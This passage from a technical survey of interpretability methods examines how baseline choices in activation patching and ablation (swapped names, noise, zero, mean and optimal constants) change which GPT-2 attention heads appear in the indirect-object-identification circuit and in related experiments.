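Edge overlap also predicted poorly whether steering would work. For sycophancy, a new same-domain control had an overlap of 0.200 and lost four-fifths of the steering effect, while redrawing all the prompts gave an overlap of 0.224 and lost none of it. The direction of the steering vector was a better predictor, with a cosine similarity of 0.45 for the new control and 0.77 for the redrawn prompts. The loss with the same-domain control also shows that matching the format of the target prompts does not always preserve the effect.

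### Subtracting attention to the previous word

Attention heads offer a simple example of a positional confound. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured how strongly each head attends from "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning.

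In these phrases, the disambiguating word always comes just before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous word whatever it is would score well. To control for this, Rivière and Trott calculated each head's average attention from every token to the one before it, and subtracted this average from the head's attention to the disambiguating word. The difference was still significantly positive for 11 of the 384 heads in the language model Pythia-410M.

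This subtraction does not fully remove the effect of position, because a head's attention to the previous word can vary within a sentence. For example, a head might give the previous word a weight of 0.8 when the current word is a noun and 0.3 otherwise. Its average might be 0.4, so it would pass by a wide margin even if it were insensitive to meaning.

In a smaller model, Pythia-14M, for example, subtracting an average and moving the disambiguating word gave opposite results for two heads in layer 3. At the end of training, head 2 still attended significantly more to the disambiguating word than to previous words in general. But when Rivière and Trott separated that word from the ambiguous one, as in "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 attended mainly to "of". Another head kept attending to the disambiguating word after the move, although its difference in the subtraction test was no longer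 significant by the end of training.

Some heads in Pythia-410M were more robust and still attended to the disambiguating word after it moved, or when it was a verb or noun instead of a modifier. Rivière and Trott give head 14 in layer 1 as an example for all three tests.

The heads that passed these tests were not very important individually. Rivière and Trott measured performance by how well distances between the model's representations of a word predicted people's judgments of whether its meanings were related. In the intact model, these distances explained about 52% of the variation in the judgments. Disabling one of the six most robust heads lowered the explained variation by only about 0.1 percentage points more than disabling a less robust head from the same layer, averaged over all layers. The best-performing layer showed no such difference. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads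 may perform the same function.

They also point out that the heads might combine a modifier with any noun, ambiguous or not. Using "marinated pork" as the control for "marinated lamb" would test this. If the heads responded equally to both, they would not be specific to ambiguity, but the model could still need them to resolve it. Subtracting the response to "marinated pork" would then exclude these heads from the results.

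### Matching the length of texts

Matching a control on one property can also change others. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, studied this problem in brain imaging. They used features of images and their written descriptions to predict the brain activity of two people looking at the images. For each type of description, they measured how much the image features improved on predictions from the text alone.

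The descriptions were either short captions or longer narratives. The table shows results for one participant's place-selective brain regions. Accuracy is a correlation adjusted for noise in the recordings, and the last column was calculated from unrounded values.

| Description | Average words | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from text and image | Added by image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One caption | 10.4 | 0.546 | 0.642 | 0.095 |
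| Narrative | 41.3 | 0.557 | 0.641 | 0.084 |
| Four captions | 41.7 | 0.606 | 0.659 | 0.053 |

The image's apparent contribution is 0.012 higher with one caption than with the narrative, but 0.031 lower with four captions, which together are about as long as the narrative. The other participant's results reversed in the same way, from +0.015 to −0.023. The images, brain recordings and image features stayed the same, so only the text can explain the change.

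Nadolskis and colleagues then replaced the content words in the descriptions with random ones, so that the text no longer described the image. The difference between one scrambled caption and a scrambled narrative was 0.122 in one participant and 0.138 in the other. With four scrambled captions, it fell to 0.017 and 0.022, a reduction of about 85%. Approximately matching the lengths therefore removed most of what had looked like a difference between two kinds of description.

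Length may not be the only cause. Four people wrote the four captions, and they probably mentioned the main objects repeatedly, whereas one person produced each narrative. Nadolskis and colleagues also matched the lengths by cutting the narratives to exactly the caption's word count, keeping either the opening words or a passage from the middle. The results from these two versions differed by about 0.02, more than the original difference between one caption and a full narrative. Even an exact length match therefore leaves more than one possible baseline.

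## Which heads appear when different names are changed in indirect-object prompts?

Captions and narratives are hard to match because they differ in so many ways. In a short prompt made from a template, however, a researcher can change one name and keep every other word the same.

The best-studied case is *indirect object identification* (IOI). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Mary, who receives the drink, is the *indirect object*, and John, who gives it, is the *subject*. The baseline depends on which names are changed, and with some baselines, localization misses whole classes of important heads.

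### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the correct name, the indirect object, exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average and was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

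*Interpretability in the Wild* proposes that the model follows a simple algorithm: find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that is left. The preprint attributes this algorithm to 26 heads, while the conference abstract says 28. The table lists the 26 from the preprint.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Adds to the residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
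| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | word after first "John" | first "John" | the name just before this word |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the name occurred before |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | second "John" | word after first "John" | where the name occurred before |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
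| Name-mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | "Mary" | the opposite of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | varies | little, unless the name-movers fail |

At the word after the first "John", previous-token heads store the information that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first one. Induction heads locate the first "John" indirectly, by matching the second "John" to the information stored at the word after the first. Both types of head add information about the first "John"'s position.

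At the final "to", S-inhibition heads pick up this information from the second "John" and pass it to the name-movers, which shifts their attention away from "John". The name-movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Two of the duplicate-token heads, L0H1 and L3H0, were also among the four that Balogh initially singled out for detecting repeated words.

The negative name-movers lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats one of them, L10H7, as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word the model is about to copy from earlier in the text.

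Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only when they knocked out all three name-movers at once. The logit difference fell by just 5% because the backup heads took over the copying. Patching one head at a time would therefore understate their importance, whichever names change.

### Three unrelated names

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues needed a baseline without a correct answer, so they used prompts with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

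Wang and colleagues used this baseline in two ways. The first was *path patching*, which replaces what one head sends to a chosen later component with what it sends on the three-name version of the same sentence. The other heads keep their original outputs, so the result shows only the direct effect. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits and found the name-movers and negative name-movers. They then looked for heads that influence the name-movers' attention, and worked backwards to the start of the circuit.

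The second use was to test the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over three-name prompts. Averaging keeps what is constant across the prompts, such as the grammar and the fact that a particular word is a name, but removes what varies, such as which names appear. The average also contains no sign of a repeated name, because none of the prompts repeats one.

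Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would not work, because they all contain a repeated name. The researchers first tried this and found that knocking out the duplicate-token and induction heads had little effect. The heads' average output no longer identified the repeated name, but it still indicated that there was one.

Wang and colleagues also took a separate average for each template. The third token is a name in "Then, John and Mary" but a conjunction in "When John and Mary", so an average over both templates would mix the two roles. Replacing a head's output with that average could disrupt the model's handling of grammar as well as names.

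Path patching uses a matching sentence with the same place and object, whereas the test of the whole circuit uses an average over many places and objects. A head outside the circuit that represents "store" would therefore lose this information in the whole-circuit test but keep it under path patching.

When everything outside the circuit was set to its average, the circuit produced a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. This score does not establish that the list of heads is complete, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference.

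### Two signals about the repeated name

S-inhibition heads could keep the name-movers from attending to a particular name or a particular position. To separate a *token signal* (which name repeats) from a *position signal* (where it first occurred), Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads from altered prompts into the original. The table shows the names in the altered prompts and the resulting logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

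| Names in the altered prompt | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … John (original) | same | same | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | unrelated | same | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | reversed | same | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | same | reversed | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | unrelated | reversed | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

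They summarize the results with a sum of two effects:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

In the formula, p is 1 if the position signal is the same and −1 if it is reversed, while t is 1 if the token signal is the same, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. The formula's predictions are too low in all six cases, by 0.28 on average, so a slight preference for "Mary" may reach the output without passing through these heads.

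Wang and colleagues then patched the duplicate-token and induction heads. Changing the position signal in these heads' outputs caused at least 88% of the drop that patching the S-inhibition heads had caused. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8% of that drop.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes duplicate-token heads as passing on both the name and its position. The patching results suggest that the model makes little use of the name from these heads. S-inhibition heads may instead get the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to that word.

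### Predicting which heads each baseline reveals

Patching reveals only heads whose output differs between the two prompts, so a researcher can use the roles above to predict which classes of head will appear when particular names change. The table gives these predictions for five altered versions of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Previous-token | Duplicate-token and induction | S-inhibition | Name-mover and negative |
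| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary and John … Mary | no change | point to "Mary" | both signals reversed | favour or oppose "John" |
| Mary and John … Alice | no change | find no repetition | both signals lost | no clear preference |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | record new names | no change in position | only token signal changes | favour or oppose "Alice" |
| John and Mary … John | record names in new order | point to new position | only position signal changes | no change |
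| Alice and Bob … Charlie | record new names | find no repetition | both signals lost | no clear preference |

Wang and colleagues' patching results test some of these entries directly. The "no change" entries for previous-token heads follow from the architecture. Attention heads cannot use later tokens, so all activations before the first altered word are identical in the two runs, and patching them has no effect. The remaining entries are predictions.

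### Changing only the second "John"

Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reverses the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda say in their table of corruptions for this task that this change traces the value and position of the indirect object. It should reveal every class of heads that acts at the second name or later, except the backup heads. The result of −3.16 for the S-inhibition heads supports this for that class.

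The previous-token heads would score zero at the word after the first "John", even though the induction heads depend on them. A component that responds the same way to any repeated name would also go undetected, because both prompts repeat a name.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) patched heads at the last token between prompts that differ only in the repeated name. The smallest set that reliably made GPT-2 small give the other prompt's answer contained three heads, and no single head or pair among all 144 was enough. A search at the last token cannot find heads that act at earlier tokens, so this result does not contradict the 26-head circuit.

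Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" removes the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda list this as a way to trace what is specific to the IOI setting, such as whether a name repeats at all. The same classes of heads should appear as when "Mary" replaces "John", but with smaller raw effects. If both signals disappear, p and t are 0, and the formula predicts a logit difference of 0 instead of a reversal. Patching the S-inhibition heads would then lower the logit difference by about 3.6, compared with 6.7 when "Mary" repeats.

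A researcher who keeps heads above a fixed raw cutoff could select fewer with "Alice" than with "Mary". Normalizing the logit difference should remove most of this discrepancy, because the gap between the clean and corrupted runs also shrinks with "Alice".

The label "ABC" can refer to two different baselines. Wang and colleagues use it for a baseline with three new names, while *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing localization methods, uses it for a prompt in which only the second "John" changes. Both versions contain three different names, but only Wang and colleagues' version changes the first clause and can reveal the previous-token heads there.

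### Renaming everyone

The prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to" changes all the names but keeps the pattern of repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda use this kind of change to trace where the model represents the names themselves. Name-mover heads should stand out because they copy "Alice" instead of "Mary".

With this baseline, the duplicate-token and induction heads should look unimportant, and their effect was indeed less than 8%. The S-inhibition heads should look only moderately important. Patching them lowered the logit difference by 1.10, about a quarter of the 4.54 drop when only the position signal changed. A researcher who used only this baseline might conclude that the model hardly needs to detect repetition.

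The effect of patching the previous-token heads is harder to predict. In the changed prompt, they record "Bob" instead of "John" in the first clause, so patching their outputs into the original prompt should prevent the induction heads from matching the second "John". But the duplicate-token heads could still find the first "John" directly, so the overall effect might be small.

Exchanging "Mary" and "John" throughout the sentence also preserves the position signal while reversing the token signal. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) ablates the heads outside a chosen set by replacing their outputs with those from the exchanged prompt. A head that supplied only the position of the repeated name could be left out of the set without reducing performance, because its replacement output would still be correct.

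*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also exchanges the two names, but intervenes on the name-movers L9H6 and L9H9. The exchange suits this intervention well because it switches which name those heads copy.

### Swapping the first two names

In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is still "Mary". The name-movers and negative name-movers should therefore produce nearly the same output as before, so patching them should have little effect. Heads that copy the answer to the output would then look irrelevant to the task.

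The S-inhibition heads, by contrast, have a large effect. Patching them from the swapped prompt lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model gave "John" the higher logit even though the correct answer to both prompts is "Mary". The patched signal steers attention away from the position that holds "John" in the swapped prompt and "Mary" in the original.

The normalized logit difference does not work for this baseline because the clean and corrupted runs give the same answer, so researchers have to report the raw change instead.

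Heimersheim and Nanda's table has a row for changing the positions of the names, but the example in that row exchanges the two names throughout the prompt. This changes the identity of the indirect object and keeps its position, which matches their description of the traced property. Swapping only the first two names would change the indirect object's position and keep its identity.

### Changing all three names

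Replacing the original names with Alice, Bob and Charlie should change the output of nearly every class of head. The previous-token heads are now visible, along with the heads that detect repetition and those that copy the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing all the names to find and confirm all the relevant components, and Wang and colleagues used this change for the same purpose.

The drawback is that a large effect reveals little about a head's role. L8H6 would stand out in the same way whether it carried the repeated name, that name's position or both. Wang and colleagues needed narrower changes to separate the two signals. Adding random noise to the names' representations has a similar drawback, because it disturbs several properties at once.

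Some backup heads should be visible only when the names themselves change. Wang and colleagues found that two of them, L10H2 and L11H9, attend equally to the first "John" and to "Mary" and copy both, so swapping the order of these names or changing who gives the drink should leave the heads' output much the same.

Even with three new names, much of the prompt stays the same, including the sentence structure, the place and the object. The indirect object also occurs only once in both the original prompts and the baseline, so comparing them can't show what the model does when it occurs twice.

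### When "Mary" also repeats

The published algorithm discards every repeated name, so it has no name left to output if both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before "John" appeared again. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher logit 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the drop.

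The model does worse when "Mary" repeats, but still much better than the algorithm would. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compared the full model with the original 26-head circuit on prompts in which "Mary" occurs once, twice or three times. They also searched for new circuits on the prompts that repeat "Mary". The table gives the logit differences.

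| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperforms the model it is meant to explain. When "Mary" occurs three times in the prompt, the circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the model's. Nainani and colleagues trace this to the averages that replace everything outside the circuit, and call the effect "S2 Hacking".

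The circuit is defined by which heads belong to it and where in the sentence each one acts. Its duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", because that was the only repeated name in the prompts used to find the circuit. The test replaces these heads' outputs at the second "Mary" with averages, which removes the evidence that "Mary" is repeated and leaves only the evidence that "John" is. The test therefore steers the circuit toward the correct answer.

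The heads' attention is consistent with this explanation. L8H6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but attends more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. L7H3 and L7H9 strongly favour the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually answers correctly.

It is less clear why these heads favour "John". In these prompts, "John" is always the last name before the answer, so a preference for the most recent repeated name would be enough to explain it. Prompts that put the second "Mary" after the second "John" could test this.

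The new circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original. For prompts that contain "Mary" twice, Nainani and colleagues added ten connections to the original 110, so that the duplicate-token and previous-token heads could also process the second "Mary". They added another ten for prompts that contain "Mary" three times. The new circuits reproduce 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference, whereas the original circuit exceeded it on these prompts. The original study had therefore found the relevant heads, but its description of what they do was too simple.

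The order of the names matters too. When "Mary" repeats once, the model's logit difference is 2.83 if "Mary" comes first and 1.20 if "John" does. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the previous-token head L2H2 selects between the repeated names, because it attends about twice as strongly to whichever name comes first. In this circuit, however, a stronger record of "Mary" should help the induction heads detect the repetition and so suppress the correct answer. L2H2 alone should therefore make the logit difference smaller, not larger, when "Mary" comes first.

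### A newer study with a narrower baseline

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits in seven variants of the IOI task. One variant, "filler", adds a sentence in which Mary is talking on the phone. GPT-2 small answered 68.4% of these prompts correctly, compared with at least 98.8% of the ordinary ones.

For this variant, the study still uses a corrupted prompt with three different names. In every variant but one, it replaces only the second "John" with a random name. In the exception, two people give the drink together, and the study changes both of their names at the second mention.

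In the filler prompts, "Mary" therefore repeats in both the clean and the corrupted run. The second "Mary" comes before the altered name, so all activations at that token are identical in both runs. The connections that Nainani and colleagues had to add at the second "Mary" would have zero measured effect in these prompts.

In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the filler prompts, slightly higher than the 0.56 of the circuit found on the filler prompts themselves. The ordinary circuit therefore transfers well, but the result does not show that it can detect the repetition of "Mary", because the activations that replace everything outside the circuit still carry that information.

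The baseline in Nainani and colleagues' test had the opposite problem, because it removed the repetition of "Mary". A more informative baseline for filler prompts would replace the second "Mary" with a new name and keep both occurrences of "John". Patching could then locate the components that respond to the repetition of the indirect object.

### The word "and"

The word between the first two names is also constant in Wang and colleagues' prompts. All 15 templates use "and", and so does the three-name baseline.

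In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found features that mark whether the repeated name came before or after "and". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a similar mechanism for prompts that begin with "John and Mary". At the second "John", induction features detect the "and" that followed the first "John". Later features use this to retrieve "Mary", the name after "and".

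Wang and colleagues had expected the position signal to depend mainly on the distance between the two occurrences of "John". As evidence, they patched the S-inhibition heads from prompts with a longer opening, and the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57. This rules out a signal based on the name's absolute position. But the longer opening also kept the first "John" on the same side of "and", so the signal could depend on either the distance or the side.

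Swapping the first two names cannot distinguish between the explanations either, because it changes both the distance and which side of "and" each name is on. Adding words between the two clauses would change only the distance. If patching the S-inhibition heads from those longer prompts still left the logit difference unchanged, distance would be an unlikely explanation.

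## Do noise, zero, average and swapped-prompt baselines find the same components?

Changing one name works well in indirect-object prompts because every other token stays in place. Many behaviours have no such pair of prompts, so researchers also use baselines that need no second prompt, such as zeros, averages and random noise. These baselines can select different components than a swapped prompt does. In three experiments by Zhang and Nanda on GPT-2 small, which scored heads by logit difference, the heads found with noise and those found with swapped tokens had Jaccard overlaps of 0.3, 0.88 and 1.

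### Six kinds of baseline

Let A(x) be a component's activation on the input x. The table gives six ways to replace it.

| Baseline | What replaces A(x) | What a drop in performance suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | a vector of zeros | the model needs the activation, including any part that is the same on every input |
| Mean | the average of A over a set of inputs | the model needs something that varies within the set |
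| Resampled | A(x′), for an input x′ drawn at random from the set | the same, or the information from x′ misleads the model |
| Swapped prompt | A on a version of x with a few tokens changed | the model needs what differs between the two prompts |
| Gaussian noise | A on x, after adding random noise to some tokens' embeddings | the model needs information from those tokens |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | the model needs information about x that no constant can supply |

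An *embedding* is the vector that represents a token before the first layer. Meng and colleagues introduced the noise method in 2022 as *causal tracing*. They usually restored clean activations in the noisy run to find which ones brought the answer back. Terms vary between papers. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, call replacing activations with those from a swapped prompt "resample ablation".

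The optimal constant comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They define it as

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E averages over the task's inputs. Because a* has no formula, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

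Suppose one number in a head's output is 10 on half the prompts for a task and 14 on the other half. On a prompt where it is 14, zero ablation changes it by 14 and mean ablation changes it by 2. Resampling changes it by 4 half the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A swapped prompt changes it by 4 if that prompt belongs to the other half. The optimal constant depends on what later layers do with the number, and it may be far from the mean if they respond nonlinearly.

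The baselines also differ in how far they take the model from its normal activity. A head may never output zero, or the average of 12 in the example. Noise creates embeddings that match no real token. Resampled and swapped activations are values the component does produce, but they can still be inconsistent with the rest of the run. Li and Janson point out that a model's components are so closely related that almost any replacement creates a combination the model would never produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also found unnatural internal states across a wide range of intervention methods.

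Li and Janson therefore distinguish two kinds of damage. *Deletion* removes information about the input, and *spoofing* inserts false information. Suppose a model relies on one component to choose between two answers. The component is equally important whatever replaces it, but the loss depends on the replacement. If the replacement deletes the information, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the replacement comes from a prompt with the other answer, the model is certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite.

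### Noise and swapped subjects in factual recall

Zhang and Nanda systematically compared corruption methods, and believe they were the first to do so. They used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The two prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens.

They corrupted the subject either by swapping in the other prompt's subject or by adding Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. They then restored the clean outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers at the subject's last token.

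The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise and five layers at a time, which fits Meng and colleagues' claim that early-to-middle MLP layers recall facts. The peak was much weaker with swapped subjects. Noise gave a peak two to five times higher than swapped subjects did across different numbers of layers.

A likely reason is that a swapped subject preserves some of the relevant information. Kinkakuji Temple is also a landmark in a city, so patching only has to restore which landmark it is. Noise may also destroy the information that the subject is a landmark in a city. But noise does not always exaggerate localization, and this explanation doesn't account for Zhang and Nanda's results on arithmetic in GPT-J (6 billion parameters). Swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did for addition and subtraction, and the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication.

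When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time in GPT-2 XL, neither method gave a strong peak in the middle layers. The sharp peak in the original result depended on both noise and restoring several layers together.

### Which heads each method detects

Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 indirect object identification prompts, either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding. They then restored the clean output of one head at a time in the corrupted run.

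A head counts as *detected* if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average effect. The table lists the detected heads for three measures of performance. *KL divergence* measures how far the model's probabilities for all tokens are from those in the clean run.

| Baseline | Measure | Restoring the head helps | Restoring the head hurts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap | logit difference | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
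| Swap | probability | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7 |
| Swap | KL divergence | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | logit difference | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | probability | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 | L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 | L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |

Zhang and Nanda stress that the two methods detect different heads regardless of the measure, but the amount of disagreement varies widely. With logit difference, the two lists of heads differ only in L3H0, so their Jaccard overlap is 7/8 (0.88). The overlap is 0.63 with KL divergence and 0.44 with probability.

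Every detected head belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but both methods missed most of that circuit, including two of the three name-movers. A missed head may still have a real effect. The cutoff depends on the standard deviation, so a few very large effects can raise the cutoff enough to exclude moderate ones.

The probability measure can miss a harmful head, such as the negative name-mover L11H10. After the swap, the model gives "Mary" a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, short of the 0.027 cutoff. With noise, "Mary" starts at 0.13, so restoring a harmful head can lower the probability further.

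Zhang and Nanda also tried changing the first two names and leaving the second "John" alone. With logit difference, noise and random replacement names detected the same five heads: the three name-movers and the two negative name-movers. Swapping the second "John" detected seven heads, but only three were among these five, an overlap of 0.33. In this task, which names the researchers corrupted mattered more than whether they used noise or other names.

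The two methods agreed much less on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". Replacing "45" with "01" identified five heads by logit difference, four of which appear in circuits from earlier work. Using noise instead identified eight heads, including only three of those five, for an overlap of 0.3.

### A helpful head that looks harmful

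L0H10, a duplicate-token head, has the wrong sign in the noise results. It normally helps the model answer "Mary", but restoring its clean output in the noisy run made the answer worse.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts the model's normal processing. L0H10 is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embeddings directly, and its attention to the first "John" largely disappears. This explains why the head stops working in the noisy run, but not why restoring its normal output does harm. Perhaps later components respond abnormally to the restored signal because they still receive the noisy vector for the second name, but Zhang and Nanda did not test this.

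The name-movers also show signs of disruption. In clean prompts, these heads give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When "Mary" replaces the second "John", they attend to the first "John" in the same way. With noise, they divide their attention more evenly, giving 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John".

An even split is weak evidence of a malfunction, because the name-movers should also split their attention between the names in a normal prompt that repeats neither. Stronger evidence comes from restoring the S-inhibition heads, which direct the name-movers' attention. This brought the normalized logit difference back to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise, so something else in the noisy run was still interfering with the answer.

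Noise is also hard to calibrate. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still answer correctly, which leaves little for patching to restore.

### Why a swap might miss duplicate-token heads

Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" detected no duplicate-token heads. This may be because the swapped prompt still repeats a name, so restoring any part of a head's output that only signals a repetition has no effect. This explanation is an inference, not a finding of Zhang and Nanda's.

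This can't be the whole explanation, because the induction head L5H5 also responds to repetition and the swap did detect it. The duplicate-token heads may have had effects below the cutoff, since several heads encode the same position and restoring one leaves the others still indicating "Mary".

Noise isn't clearly better at finding these heads either. L3H0 was the only one it detected with the right sign, and Balogh later reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends to earlier text in general. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" would be a cleaner test, because it removes the repetition without introducing an unnatural embedding.

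### Noising, denoising and logic gates

All of Zhang and Nanda's experiments used denoising, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run. Noising instead puts corrupted activations into a clean run, and the corruption can come from any source, not just random noise.

The table shows the earlier example of a component C that depends on A and B, with 1 for the clean signal and 0 for the corrupted one. C is an AND gate if it needs the clean signal from both A and B, and an OR gate if it needs it from only one.

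| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | How to produce this row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | clean run |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | noise A, or denoise B |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | noise B, or denoise A |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | corrupted run |

Noising starts from the top row and denoising from the bottom one. With one input changed at a time, noising therefore finds the inputs to AND gates and misses those to OR gates, while denoising does the opposite. (Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same cases, but their account of noising the OR gate twice has "denoising" where it should have "noising".)

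The experiment that changed the first two names detected none of the S-inhibition heads, although its corrupted prompt, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a drink to", repeats no name and so should remove their signal. The cause is probably an AND gate, since the name-movers need both the S-inhibition signal and the name itself to answer "Mary". Denoising the S-inhibition heads restores the signal, but "Mary" is no longer in the prompt for the name-movers to copy. Noising the same heads in the original prompt should reveal their importance.

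Backup heads behave more like inputs to an OR gate. Zero, mean and resample ablation usually overwrite parts of a clean run, so they work like noising and can understate the importance of a head that has a backup. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution.

### Removing information with the least damage

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers on the indirect-object task. The table shows the average increase in loss and how closely each baseline's ranking of components matches the ranking from prompts with three new names.

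| Baseline | Average increase in loss | Rank correlation with swapped prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Swapped prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |

Zero ablation's ranking differs most from the others. On average, resampling does about as much damage as zero ablation, probably because the task has several templates. A random prompt often has a different word at the same position, so its activations insert irrelevant information about grammar and topic.

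No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than the optimal constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss from zeros, means or resampled activations must come from spoofing.

This guarantee doesn't cover swapped prompts, whose activations still carry information about the original input. For the typical component, the optimal constant causes 89% as much loss as the swapped prompt, but its average loss across components is only 12% as high. A minority of components must therefore account for most of the gap, and these could include the heads researchers most want to find.

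Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants might activate mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task, although they think this is unlikely for complex tasks. With their method, the best circuit with 1,000 connections had 32% lower loss than with swapped prompts and 88% lower loss than with resampled activations. Some of this improvement could come from the constants helping the circuit.

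They also used an optimal constant in place of noise for causal tracing in GPT-2 XL. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% under noise. For groups of layers centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant gave a sharper contrast between layers than noise did. Noise had itself given a sharper contrast than swapped subjects for the MLP layers, so a sharp peak is a poor guide to which baseline is right.

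### When zeros and averages agree

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The two should therefore agree when the average is close to zero.

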